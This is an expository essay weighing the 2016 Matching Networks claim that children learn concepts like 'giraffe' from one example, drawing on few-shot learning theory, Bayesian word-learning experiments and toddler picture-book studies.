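# Learning a Concept from One Labelled Example: The 2016 Matching Networks Claim and the Evidence on It

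## The claim, its origins and the terms needed to test it

One-shot learning means learning to recognise a new class from a single labelled example. Psychologists study it in people, especially children learning the names of things. Computer scientists study it in programs that sort images, where the usual methods need many examples of each class. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), by Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, opens its introduction with this contrast between people and programs. They wrote that people learn new concepts with "very little supervision", and that a child can generalise "giraffe" "from a single picture in a book", while the best deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers, which learn from data) "need hundreds or thousands of examples".

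There are two claims here, one about people and one about the machines of 2016. Either could be true without the other, and they need different evidence. Vinyals and colleagues cite no study of children for the giraffe, which they use in their introduction as an everyday example of why an engineering problem is worth solving.

In machine learning, "supervision" means giving the learner labels, such as the name of what a picture shows. A three-year-old who hears "giraffe" once, while looking at one picture, has had one label for giraffes, but has also spent three years looking at horses, legs, necks and picture books, and hearing adults name things. So the claim about children could be literally true even if nearly all of the learning happened before the child saw the picture. The question is how much the child learned from that one example.

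### The terms, with one child and one giraffe

Suppose a parent shows a child a picture of a giraffe and says "giraffe". Later, at the zoo, the child sees a real giraffe and has to name it. The picture with its name is the *support set*, the few labelled examples the learner gets for the task. The animal at the zoo is the *query*, the unlabelled item to classify.

Researchers test this in a fixed format, the *N-way K-shot task*. The learner gets K labelled examples of each of N classes it has not trained on, and must then assign each new example, called a query, to one of those classes. For example, if the parent shows the child one picture each of a giraffe, a tapir, an okapi, a camel and a moose, and the child must then give a new animal one of those five names, that is a 5-way 1-shot task. Guessing scores 1/N on average, which is 20% with five classes and 5% with twenty. "Few-shot" means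 that K is small.

The dogs, cows and horses that the child could already name correspond to what machine learning researchers call the *background set*, the labelled examples of other classes on which a model trains before it is given the new ones. Lake, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2011), in *One shot learning of simple visual concepts*, used that name for the 25 alphabets from which their program learned before they tested it on 25 others. *Prior training* is a wider term for everything learned before the one example, with or without labels, so it includes the things the child has seen without anyone naming them.

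An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network produces from an input, so that similar inputs get lists that are close together. One network that Vinyals and colleagues built turns a small image of a handwritten character into 64 numbers. In the zoo example, a good embedding would place the drawn giraffe closer to the living giraffe than to a living horse, even though the drawing is flat and the living giraffe is standing at an odd angle. Children must have something that does the same job, though nobody can extract it as a list of numbers.

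The remaining term is *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. The picture in the book fits the adult meaning of "giraffe", but it fits "anything with brown patches", "animal eating leaves" and "this particular animal" just as well. A child who goes to the zoo expecting the shape to matter and the leaves not to is relying on an inductive bias, because the picture alone doesn't favour that generalisation over the others.

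The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues in *Do constraints on word meanings reflect prelinguistic cognitive architecture?* that such expectations must be strong. Young children learn over nine words a day, often settling on the adult meaning after a few hearings in a single context, and she concludes that the inductive processes behind this "must be highly constrained". Part of the constraint comes from grammar, since words of different syntactic categories differ systematically in meaning and children use this. For example, "a giraffe" suggests that the word names a countable thing, whereas "some milk" suggests a substance. Carey's figure is a few hearings rather than one. A bias need not be inborn, since prior training can produce it, so the two terms overlap.

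### Why a network of 2016 needed so many pictures

A neural network holds what it has learned in its weights, which number in the millions for a large image classifier. Training changes them through gradient descent. The program shows the network a labelled picture, measures the error L of its answer, and shifts every weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number, often 0.01 or less. One giraffe picture therefore changes each weight only slightly, and the model learns the class "giraffe" only over many such updates. Vinyals and colleagues favour this explanation, attributing the slowness mostly to the "parametric aspect" of the model, meaning that every example has to be encoded in the parameters.

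One large step can make the network worse at recognising horses and cows, because it uses the same weights for them as for the giraffe. This effect is known as catastrophic forgetting. A step fitted to one picture also fits incidental details, such as the grass and the colour of the page. When Vinyals and colleagues continued to train an ordinary classifier's features on only the support set, they saw "massive overfitting", although strong regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting its data too closely) let the extra training help in some cases.

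Nearest-neighbour methods avoid all of this. Such a program stores the giraffe picture with its label, and when a query arrives it measures the distance to every stored picture and returns the label of the closest. Storing the picture is all the learning required, and it leaves the old classes intact. But the method depends on how distance is measured. Comparing raw pixels, Vinyals and colleagues got 23.0% on 5-way 1-shot tasks with ordinary photographs, against 20% for guessing. Even a crude distance can work well with enough examples. Lake and colleagues cite 95% for a simple nearest-neighbour method on handwritten digits with about 6,000 examples of each. The two figures are not a controlled comparison, because digits are much easier than photographs, but they suggest that with one stored example, accuracy depends almost entirely on knowing which differences to ignore.

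I take this as a reason to doubt that slow updates are the whole story.

 

An older explanation, from statistics, is that one example provides too little evidence to estimate a model's parameters. In *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories*, Li, Fergus and Perona (2006) describe an object category with a fairly small model of four parts, each with an appearance and a position. Even this model has 107 parameters, and they write that estimating them from the data alone would in principle take a few hundred examples. A better memory makes storage faster, but only prior knowledge can make up for the missing evidence. Matching Networks use both remedies by comparing a query with stored examples in an embedding learned from other classes.

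The figure of "hundreds or thousands" agrees with the rules of thumb of the period. The 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, puts acceptable performance at around 5,000 labelled examples per category. Google's *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2017) describes a 101-layer network that still trained on the same million ImageNet photographs as its predecessors, or roughly a thousand for each of ImageNet's thousand classes. The engineer Pete Warden (2017), in *How many images do you need to train a neural network?*, found that training from scratch gets harder once the number of images falls to the low hundreds. But he adds that a network already trained on many photographs can usually learn new classes of the same sort from ten or twenty examples each. His evidence is anecdotal, as he admits, but a difference of a factor of ten or more is hard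 to attribute to chance impressions.

### Where the idea came from

Much of the early motivation for learning from one example rests on a number from the psychologist Irving Biederman (1987), which later accounts have changed. Biederman proposed that people recognise objects as arrangements of 36 simple volumes, such as cylinders and bricks. To check that 36 would be enough, he made a generous estimate of how many objects people can tell apart. He counted fewer than 1,500 common categories, such as "chair" and "elephant", doubled that to be safe, and allowed ten visibly different types of each, which gave 30,000 objects. Someone who knew that many by age eighteen would have learned 4.5 a day. A six-year-old would have needed to learn 13.5 a day, or about one per waking hour, and Biederman took this rate as a sign that his estimate was generous.

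Later writers presented Biederman's estimate as a fact about childhood, often saying that children know 10,000 to 30,000 categories by the age of six. Li and colleagues put the number at more than 10,000 and cite Biederman. But his own footnote says an average six-year-old knows under 10,000 words, of which about a tenth are concrete count nouns. That implies at most a thousand named kinds of object, or one learned every two days.

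The difference matters because Li and colleagues argue from the rate: a young child learns many categories a day, so it seems unlikely that each one takes a large set of training images. But the rate doesn't show how many examples each category took. Children can learn hundreds of categories at the same time, see each one dozens of times over several months, and still finish learning several in a day. The argument makes one-shot learning plausible but doesn't prove it.

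What Li and colleagues built is better evidence, though about machines. They had already outlined the idea in *A Bayesian approach to unsupervised one-shot learning of object categories*: learn a few categories the slow way, then use what they have in common to learn the next one from one to five images. In the 2006 version, the program fits its 107-parameter model to three categories, for instance spotted cats, faces and airplanes. It summarises the results as a prior, a probability distribution p(θ) over the parameters θ that says which settings are typical of real objects. A single picture of a motorbike then updates the prior by Bayes' rule:

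p(θ | picture) ∝ p(picture | θ) · p(θ)

The test was to tell 50 images that contained the object from 50 that did not. For faces, the prior alone scored 50%, which is chance, and adding one face image raised the score to 82%. Maximum likelihood, a standard method that uses no prior, could not produce a model from one image. Adding categories to the prior reduced the error up to about eight categories, after which the trend became unclear.

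The 82% figure comes from a yes-or-no test, however, and any one-shot score depends on how many alternatives the test offers. When Li and colleagues had their program choose among all 101 categories in their collection, it was right 10.4% of the time with three training images per category, compared with about 1% for guessing.

Lake and colleagues moved the subject to handwritten characters, partly so that people and programs could be tested on the same unfamiliar material. Their example of human learning was the Segway, which a person who has seen only one can tell from a scooter or a unicycle. They explained that "new concepts are almost never learned in a vacuum", and that a person parses the Segway into wheels, a platform and handlebars, which are already familiar. They also noted that people see and draw an enormous number of characters over a lifetime. To give machines some of that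 experience, they collected over 1,600 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people, in a dataset now known as Omniglot.

The contrast between human and machine learning was drawn well before the Matching Networks paper used its giraffe example. In 2013 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum wrote in *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process* that people can learn a visual class from one example, while machines typically require "hundreds or thousands". In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), the same three gave the figure as "tens or hundreds" and presented a program that matched people at one-shot classification of characters after learning from 30 background alphabets. The figure for machines varied with the task and method the writers had in mind, and was never a single measurement.

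### Three senses of "achievable"

Whether one-shot learning is achievable depends on what prior knowledge the learner may use and what it must be able to do after seeing the example. People interpret the term in three ways and easily switch between them.

In the *from-scratch* sense, the learner has one example and no prior learning. This would describe a newborn who sees only the giraffe picture, or a network that starts with random weights. None of the researchers above claims to have achieved this, and the failure of maximum likelihood on a single image shows how difficult it is. A from-scratch learner may still have an inductive bias, built in by its designer or by evolution. The raw-pixel comparison is a from-scratch learner with a poor bias.

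In the *prepared* sense, the learner gets one labelled example of the new class after much other learning. Examples are the child with the picture book and the programs that Li, Lake and Vinyals each built with colleagues. The amount of preparation ranges from three object categories to years of waking life, and the kind varies too. Warden expects a network trained on everyday photographs to transfer well to other everyday objects but much less well to x-rays or satellite images. Researchers call these cases in-domain and out-of-domain pre-training, respectively.

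On this reading, the contrast that Vinyals and colleagues draw is lopsided, because it compares a prepared child with a network that, on the usual figures, starts from scratch. Warden's ten or twenty examples are the fairer number for a network in 2017. That would still leave a gap between child and network, but a much smaller one than with "hundreds or thousands".

In the *full-concept* sense, learning from one example means gaining a concept that lasts and can be used flexibly. A child with the full concept of a giraffe still knows the word next month, recognises a giraffe calf lying down, can draw a rough giraffe, and understands why someone might call a tall uncle a giraffe. Lake and colleagues tested part of this in 2015. Besides classifying characters, their participants and programs drew new examples of a character, split it into pen strokes, and invented new characters in the style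 of an alphabet. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, sets a higher standard. On her account, labelling a photograph of the Golden Gate as "a bridge" is the easy part, and a learner shows that it has the concept by understanding the bridge of a nose, the bridge of a song, or a bridge loan.

An N-way K-shot task measures almost none of this. The learner chooses among a few labels immediately, with the support set still available. Matching Networks classify a new class "without any changes to the network", so they retain nothing about the giraffe when the next task brings a new support set.

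## Theory: what a single example can and cannot settle

What a learner can conclude from one labelled example depends on what it already assumes. Mathematicians and psychologists have worked out this dependence in some detail, and the simplest case involves only four objects.

### Four objects and one label

A parent points at a giraffe in a picture book and says "giraffe". The learner has to decide whether the word also applies to a living giraffe, a horse and a street lamp. The word either applies to each of them or doesn't, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. All eight are consistent with what the parent said.

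Suppose the learner guesses that the living giraffe is a giraffe and that the horse and the lamp are not. If each of the eight sets is equally likely to be the true one, the learner gets three answers right in one case, two in three cases, one in three cases and none in one case. That averages 1.5 out of three, or 50%. A learner who makes the opposite guesses also averages 50%, as does one who tosses a coin for each answer.

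David Wolpert proved the general result, now called the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. If every possible way of labelling the unseen objects counts equally, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on those objects.

Extra examples don't help here. If the parent labels three of the four objects, two sets of answers remain, and any guess about the last object is right in one of them. The theorem therefore applies to a network with a thousand giraffe pictures as much as to a child with one. Both rely on some assumption, such as that similar-looking things tend to share a name. So the theorem can't explain why the networks of 2016 needed hundreds of pictures and the child supposedly needed one.

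The theorem's average gives silly meanings ("the picture and the lamp, but not the living giraffe") the same weight as sensible ones. This is unrealistic, but it makes the theorem useful because it shows that a learner can beat 50% only when some meanings are likelier than others. The learner can't find out which ones from a single picture.

The number of examples starts to matter once the learner has a list of candidate meanings. A yes-or-no label can at best halve the list, so picking one meaning out of a thousand takes about ten labels, and a single label can decide only between two. This count suggests that one-shot learning can work only if the list is already very short, but it doesn't account for the parent's choice of which object to point at.

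### The Dalmatian called "blicket"

Psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum built a theory of word learning around that choice. In their account, which Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) set out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, a learner starts with a set of hypotheses about a new word. Each hypothesis h is a set of objects that the word might cover, and each has a prior probability p(h). After seeing examples X, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, as Li and colleagues' program did, so that p(h | X) is proportional to p(X | h) · p(h). The likelihood p(X | h) follows what Xu and Tenenbaum call the size principle. If the teacher picks examples at random from everything the word covers, then the chance of picking any particular object is one divided by the number of objects covered. For n examples that all fall within h,

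p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

and if any example falls outside h, the likelihood is zero.

Suppose someone points at a Dalmatian and says "blicket". The table gives three possible meanings, with invented sizes and priors. The prior for "dogs" is high because people usually name things at this middle level, which psychologists call the basic level.

| Meaning of "blicket" | Objects covered | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
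|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 10 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| dogs | 100 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| animals | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.004 | about 0.000001 |

For one example, the three products of prior and likelihood are 0.05/10 = 0.005, 0.90/100 = 0.009 and 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. Dividing each by their sum, 0.01405, gives the probabilities in the fourth column. To decide whether a poodle is a blicket, the learner adds up the probabilities of every meaning that includes poodles, which comes to 0.64 after one Dalmatian and 0.02 after three. The total falls because three Dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence if the word meant "dog", although every meaning is still possible.

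A yes-or-no label on the Dalmatian could not have separated these meanings, since all three cover Dalmatians. The odds shift only because the learner assumes that somebody chose the dog as a representative blicket. People do seem to consider how examples were chosen. In five experiments in Lewis and Frank's *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, learners generalised more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher had chosen the examples than when the source did not know the word. This replicated an earlier finding by Xu and Tenenbaum, though with a smaller effect.

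The prior matters even more than the sampling. With a prior of one third on each hypothesis, the same Dalmatian gives a probability of 0.90 for "Dalmatians" and 0.09 for "dogs", so the learner's best guess changes.

A learner with no preferences can't generalise sensibly. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set of objects has the same prior, the size principle always favours the set containing only the examples. In the four-object world, such a learner who sees the picture-book giraffe gives each of the other three objects, including the living giraffe and the street lamp, a 38% chance of being a giraffe.

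Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments used 15 objects of each broad type, such as animals. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) note in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* that 15 toys can be grouped into over 30,000 different sets, and that the model includes only 12 of them as hypotheses. The prior therefore excludes more than 99.9% of the conceivable meanings before the learner gets an example, and the one example helps to choose among the remaining 12.

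### Do people learn this way?

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the theory on 22 adults and then on two groups of 36 children aged three and four. The adults saw one or three photographs labelled with a new name from a puppet's language, such as "fep", and then picked out the other feps from 24 further objects. After seeing one Dalmatian, they chose 96% of the other Dalmatians, 76% of the other dogs and 9% of the other animals (averages that include similar trials with vegetables and vehicles). After seeing three Dalmatians, they chose 95% of the other Dalmatians but only 16% of the other dogs. After seeing three dogs of different breeds, they chose 91% of the other dogs.

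The children handled toys instead of photographs. In the better controlled of the two experiments with children, the experimenter named a single toy three times, so that children who saw one toy heard the word as often as those who saw three. The children extended the word to 40% of the other members of the basic-level category after one toy and to 6% after three similar ones, so the narrower meaning did not come from hearing the word repeatedly.

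The model's predictions correlated with the adults' choices at 0.89, and at 0.99 once Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the prior for basic-level categories by ten. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the multiplier to fit the data and took the hypotheses from the same adults' ratings of the objects' similarity. The children's choices fitted slightly better without the multiplier (0.91) than with it (0.89). Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that the adults' tendency to generalise from one Dalmatian to all dogs may be a convention learned through long experience with words. If so, the adults inferred more from one example than the children did because of what they had already learned.

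Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) questioned whether the narrowing had anything to do with probability. They thought that people who see three similar objects side by side compare them and notice the shared details. When they showed adults the three objects together, they replicated the original result, with people choosing 48% of the basic-level matches after one example and 11% after three. When they showed the objects one at a time for a second each, the result reversed, and people chose 31% after one example and 53% after three. Showing six objects in sequence did not restore the narrowing, although the size principle predicts that six examples narrow the meaning much more than three.

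The reversal depended on the order of the trials. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) tested 511 people online and found the narrowing with both kinds of presentation. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, then ran 12 experiments with 600 participants, varying four details in which the earlier studies differed. Their two exact copies of Xu and Tenenbaum's design gave narrowing effects of 1.27 and 1.2 standard deviations, and their copy of the sequential design reproduced the reversal, with an effect of 0.43. Of the four details, only the order of the trials reliably predicted the size of the effect. People who had already done the three-example trials also interpreted a later single example narrowly, probably because they still had the earlier set in mind.

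How broadly people generalise a word depends on the timing of the examples as well as their number. In *Word learning as category formation*, Caplan (2025) reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only the first block of trials, where order could not interfere. More examples made people's guesses narrower, showing examples one after another made them broader, and the two effects were independent. Xu and Tenenbaum's model does not account for the effect of timing. Caplan proposes a model in which the learner builds a single meaning from whichever features stand out and revises it only if later objects fit badly. This model produces both effects without comparing a list of hypotheses.

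Results from children are harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. Jenkins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 41 children and asked their parents which categories each child already knew. Under the Bayesian model, children who know more categories should narrow their guesses more, but the opposite happened. Children who knew fewer categories chose 26% of basic-level matches after one toy and none after three, while those who knew more showed no difference. The pattern was the same in a follow-up. This suggests that the model's prior differs somewhat from children's, but the reversal needs a larger test because each condition had only around ten children.

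All of these disputes concern what the second and third examples add. Responses to a single example are more relevant to one-shot learning, and they vary widely. The share of basic-level matches that people chose ranged from 16% in one of Spencer and colleagues' adult groups to 76% among Xu and Tenenbaum's students. The objects and procedures differed a little between laboratories, but everyone was given one object and one new word. Most of the variation must come from what people already knew or expected, or from the set-up of the task.

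Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment is limited evidence about how a child learns what a giraffe is from one example. The participants already knew dogs, peppers and trucks, so the example only told them which familiar category the new word named. A child who has never seen a giraffe has no such category to name. But Xu and Tenenbaum built their hypotheses by grouping objects according to how similar people judged them to be, which hints that a learner with a good sense of similarity could form a new group around the first giraffe it saw. In a neural network, the embedding supplies that sense of similarity.

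### When one example is enough in an embedding

An embedding represents each picture as a point, and the pictures of one class form a cloud around a centre. Suppose a program has one picture of each of two animals, a coati and a numbat, and labels each new picture with the class of the nearer stored picture. Neither stored picture is likely to lie at the centre of its cloud, so the boundary between the two classes will be somewhat misplaced. How much this matters depends on the shape and position of the clouds.

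Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived a formula for it. They consider two classes a and b with m examples of each, which the program averages into one "prototype" per class. The probability of misclassifying a new member of class a is H(SNR_a), where H is the tail of the bell curve. It equals 50% when the signal-to-noise ratio SNR_a is 0, 16% when the ratio is 1 and about 2% when it is 2. The main terms of the ratio are

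SNR_a ≈ ½ · [ ‖Δx₀‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m ] / √[ 1/(D_a · m) + ‖Δx₀·U_b‖²/m + ‖Δx₀·U_a‖² ]

The signal, ‖Δx₀‖², is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds divided by R_a², the squared radius of class a. The term with R_b²/R_a² compares the sizes of the clouds. It is negative when class a is more spread out than class b, which raises the error on a, so a network may mistake coatis for numbats more often than numbats for coatis. D_a is the effective number of directions in which members of class a vary. The last two terms under the root measure how much of the variation within each class runs along the line joining the two centres.

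As m grows, every term divided by m goes to zero, leaving only the signal and the variation of class a towards its rival. The terms that vanish are the effect of having few examples.

Suppose two clouds of equal size have a signal of 0.4 and no variation along the line between them. If each class varies in 50 directions, one example of each gives SNR = ½ × 0.4 × √50 ≈ 1.4, an error of about 8%. If each varies in only 10 directions, the SNR falls to 0.63 and the error rises to 26%. More directions of variation make the classes easier to learn because a randomly chosen coati then differs from the average coati mostly in ways unrelated to the difference between coatis and numbats. With a signal of 0.4, the two centres are closer together than a typical picture is to its own centre, yet with 50 directions the program gets 92% right. So the usual summary, that classes must be far apart relative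 to their spread, is right only if the spread is measured along the line between them.

Sorscher and colleagues tested this on a 50-layer network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Without changing the network's weights, they used the nearest-prototype rule to distinguish between pairs of categories from a new set of 1,000. The rule was 92.0% accurate with one example of each category and 98.6% accurate with five. On raw pixels or with an untrained network, its accuracy was between about 50% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained without category labels also did well.

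The 92% figure is for a choice between two classes, a much easier task than the 5-way tasks of the Matching Networks paper, and it applies to new photographs of the same general kind as the old ones. However, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) report in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that the formula's predictions matched the measured errors across pairs of new categories, not only the average, both in the trained network and in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques.

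Related work supports this general picture. *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (2021) argues formally that whether a model can learn from one or a few examples depends largely on high dimension and the geometry of the embedding. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) extends the signal-to-noise theory from objects to abstract rules about how the parts of an image relate. There too, a network generalises better when the centres are farther apart, when the variation spreads over more dimensions, or when less of it points towards the rival class.

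However, brains and networks may achieve this in different ways. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the theory to a large set of human brain scans. Some visual areas support accurate classification better than others, and the difference came from the distance between the centres. Across most layers of artificial networks, the improvement came from the number of dimensions. A child and a network that both recognise a giraffe after one picture could therefore be relying on different properties of what they learned earlier.

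The geometric theory predicts how well one example will work in a given embedding, but it doesn't explain how a learner acquires an embedding in which examples of an animal it has never seen already form a compact, well-separated cloud.

### Learning the bias from other tasks

Jonathan Baxter studied that problem in the 1990s, in work that includes *Learning Model Bias* (2019, the year it was posted online). He imagined a learner that faces many related tasks from the same "environment", such as recognising different animals. The learner chooses a whole family of rules that works well across the tasks it has seen, rather than one good rule for one task. Baxter proved that if the learner sees enough tasks, with enough examples of each, that family will probably also contain a good rule for new tasks from the same environment. A learner can therefore acquire its inductive bias from data. *A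 Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), which is also older than its posting date, develops the theory at greater length.

For tasks that share a common internal representation, such as an embedding, Baxter bounded the number of examples that each task needs when the learner tackles n tasks together:

examples per task = O(a + b/n)

a is roughly the number of examples a task needs when the learner already has the right representation, and b is the number needed to find that representation. O(·) means "up to a constant factor". If, for example, a is 5 and b is 1,000, a learner with one task needs 1,005 examples. With ten tasks it needs 105 for each, and with a thousand tasks it needs 6 for each, but the total rises from 1,005 to 1,050 to 6,000. The last animal seems to need few examples because those used to find the representation are spread over all the others.

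This is probably the closest theory comes to explaining how a child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture. It also explains why Li and colleagues' program at first improved as they added categories to its prior.

The bound is an upper limit with unspecified constants, so it doesn't establish whether a is one example or twenty. It also applies only to new tasks from the same environment as the old ones. A learner trained on a thousand animals has no guarantee of learning a new kind of x-ray finding from few examples, which agrees with Warden's practical experience of moving networks between kinds of image.

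### A weak and a strong prior on the same pictures

A small experiment puts Baxter's idea and Bayes' rule together. Burgess, Lloyd and Ghahramani (2017), in *One-Shot Learning in Discriminative Neural Networks*, used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. They trained a network on 80 of the classes and kept the other 20 for testing. The last layer of such a network holds one list of weights per class, and these weights determine how strongly each feature counts for or against the class. Burgess and colleagues treated the 80 lists as a sample of what class weights usually look like. They computed the mean μ̄ and the covariance Σ̄ of the lists (the covariance records which weights tend to rise and fall together), and used both as the prior for the weights w of a new class:

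p(w) = N(μ̄, Σ̄ + λI)

N is a bell-curve distribution in many dimensions, and λ controls how closely the prior keeps the new weights to the pattern of the old ones. One picture of each new class then updates this prior. The comparison was a "dumb" prior centred on zero, which used no information from the other classes.

On 5-way tasks with one example per class, where guessing scores 20%, training the last layer by ordinary gradient descent scored 30%, nearest-neighbour comparison scored 34%, and the informed prior scored almost 40%. All three methods used the same pictures and features, so the informed prior's gain of nearly ten points over gradient descent came from making better use of one example, chiefly by using the distribution of the weights of 80 other classes.

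The results depended on λ mainly at the extremes. When λ was 1 or more, the prior was so loose that it did little better than the dumb prior. When λ was 0.0001 or less, the prior was so tight that it hurt the results, particularly after 20 examples, when the pictures provided considerable evidence against it.

Forty percent is still a poor score, partly because the network was weak and classified only 30.4% of the test pictures correctly on its own 80 classes. Burgess and colleagues ran each test only 20 times and mention large variance, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

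*Discriminative k-shot learning using probabilistic models* (2017) tried several priors, some more elaborate, on the same kind of network, fitting each to the weights of 70 classes and checking how well it predicted the weights of 10 others. They all performed about equally well, and the plain bell curve with a full covariance was generally the best. The paper's explanation is that 70 examples are too few to fit anything complicated in a space with so many dimensions. This is Baxter's problem again, because the learner also needs examples to learn its prior, and each of those examples is an entire class.

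### What theory rules out

Theory rules out only part of the first of the three senses of one-shot learning. A learner with no prior training and no other inductive bias can't do better than chance on objects it hasn't seen, whether it has one example or a thousand. A learner with a built-in bias could in principle learn from one example without prior training, but the bias would have to suit the test. Sorscher and colleagues' untrained network had very little suitable bias, scoring 56% on a two-way choice even with five examples.

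The prepared sense, in which the learner gets one labelled example after much other learning, is fully consistent with the theory. Baxter's result shows how a learner can do most of the learning in advance on other classes, and the signal-to-noise formula can be used to estimate how often one example will then be enough with a particular embedding.

These theories largely leave out the full-concept sense, which requires a lasting concept that the learner can use flexibly. Their formulas concern which objects a word covers, or which of two classes a picture belongs to, and do not model whether the learner will remember the answer a month later. Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge this limit in their own work, and expect that the deeper parts of a word's meaning, such as what makes something a dog and how dogs relate to other things, "may not be so easily grasped from just a few examples".

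## Experiments on children: learning a word from a picture, and keeping it

Psychologists have run experiments that closely resemble the giraffe story. An adult reads a toddler a picture book containing something the child has never seen, names it, and then puts the real thing on the table to see whether the child will use the name for it. Toddlers often do, but the adult usually says the name several times and tests them a few minutes later.

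"Giraffe" names a kind of animal, so to generalise the word, the child in the giraffe example must apply it to other giraffes, not just match the picture to the animal it shows. The child must also remember the word, since few children see a real giraffe right after reading the book.

### From the page to the object

Ganea, Pickard and DeLoache published the experiment closest to the example in 2008. Strouse, Nyhout and Ganea (2018) describe it in *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*, a review of research on picture books. The experimenters read 15- and 18-month-olds a book that showed familiar and unfamiliar things, and told them the names. Some children got colour photographs, some got realistic colour drawings, and some got cartoons with less detail and distorted shapes. With all three kinds of book, the children could then pick out the picture of the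 unfamiliar thing when they heard its name. The 18-month-olds could also apply the name to the real object whichever book they got, but the 15-month-olds did so only after photographs and realistic drawings. Picture-book giraffes are often cartoons, so the style of the book could determine whether a young toddler can apply the word to a giraffe at the zoo.

Ganea, Preissler and colleagues (2009), in *Toddlers' referential understanding of pictures*, used the same kind of book with 50 children: 18 aged 15 months, 16 aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months. The book had photographs of six familiar things, such as a ball and a toy phone, and two unfamiliar ones, egg holders made of chrome wire and white plastic. Each egg holder appeared four times. The experimenter pointed out one with "Look, this is a blicket" and repeated the word three times. She drew attention to the other without naming it.

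For practice, the experimenter then showed the child photographs of both egg holders and asked for the blicket, praising right answers and correcting wrong ones, until the child had chosen correctly twice in a row. Most children needed two or three attempts. The researchers excluded from the results the six who had not managed this within four attempts. The remaining children handled both real egg holders for a few seconds, and at the end of the session the experimenter put both in front of them and asked for the blicket.

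This is roughly a 2-way 1-shot task, because every photograph of the blicket showed the same object. But the child had repeatedly seen the object and heard its name, and had practised with feedback, which is much more help than a parent gives by saying "giraffe" once.

Guessing scores 50% here, so the scores look better than they are. Suppose a share k of the children know the answer and the rest guess among N objects. The proportion of correct answers is then a = k + (1 − k)/N, which rearranges to

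k = (a − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

With two objects, a guess is right half the time, so a score of 77% implies that 54% of the children knew which was the blicket. The table gives this estimate for the 2009 experiment and for a second one with 47 new children, in which the real egg holders were a different colour from those in the book.

| Age | Score, same colour as in the book | Implied share who knew | Score, different colour | Implied share who knew |
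|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 77% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
| 18 months | 81% | 62% | 63% | 26% |
| 24 months | 93% | 86% | 86% | 72% |

These shares are rough, because with about 16 children in a group, one child moves the score by six points, and a child may have a faint idea of the answer rather than knowing it or guessing. Leaving out the six children who failed the practice makes little difference. If they had been included and had all guessed, the overall score for the same-coloured object would have been about 80% instead of 84%.

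A two-way choice is also weak evidence because a child can pick the better of two bad options. Ganea and colleagues mention an experiment in which three-year-olds saw a bone and a bowl of milk and had to say which was the dog. They chose the bone, which doesn't show that they think "dog" means bone. To deal with this, Ganea and colleagues also offered each child the photograph of the blicket next to the real one. At each age, between 69% and 75% of the children chose the real object, alone or together with the photograph, so most did accept the real object as a blicket.

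Even so, the youngest children had learned the word only weakly. The experimenter also asked for the blicket while offering a choice between a photograph of it and the other egg holder itself. A third of the 15-month-olds chose the wrong egg holder, apparently because they preferred a real object to a picture.

### Another member of the same kind

The test with different-coloured egg holders is closer to what Vinyals and colleagues claimed, since the giraffe at the zoo is not the one in the book. The 15- and 18-month-olds did not score reliably above chance on it, but Ganea and colleagues' samples were too small to show that children of this age can't do it. In a group of 16, at least 12 have to choose correctly before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. Together, the two younger groups made about 20 correct choices out of 31, and guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the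 time, so a modest ability is quite possible. The two-year-olds clearly had the ability, and scored only about seven points lower when the colour changed.

Similarly, children who had read the 2008 cartoon books did not extend the name even to a picture of another example in a different colour. Children may improve with age partly because they learn which differences to ignore. They come to attend to shape over colour partly by learning other words, so a two-year-old's success with the recoloured egg holder may be due in large part to the nouns that child already knew.

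Fewer of these experiments teach children the names of animals. Strouse and colleagues describe one by Tare and colleagues, who read 18- to 22-month-olds a book about nine animals and taught them a new animal name. Some children got the commercial version, which had flaps and pull tabs, and others got a scanned copy without them. Children with the plain copy extended the name to new pictures of the animal and to a model of it, while those with the flaps and tabs did not score above chance.

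Other changes to the book have a similar effect. Strouse and Ganea (2017), in *Toddlers' word learning and transfer from electronic and print books*, read 73 toddlers aged 17 to 23 months either a printed book or an electronic one on a touchscreen. Both groups learned the new name within the book, but only the printed-book group applied it in other contexts. A separate group aged 24 to 30 months did so with the electronic book too. Children can therefore learn which picture a word goes with and still not use the word for anything else.

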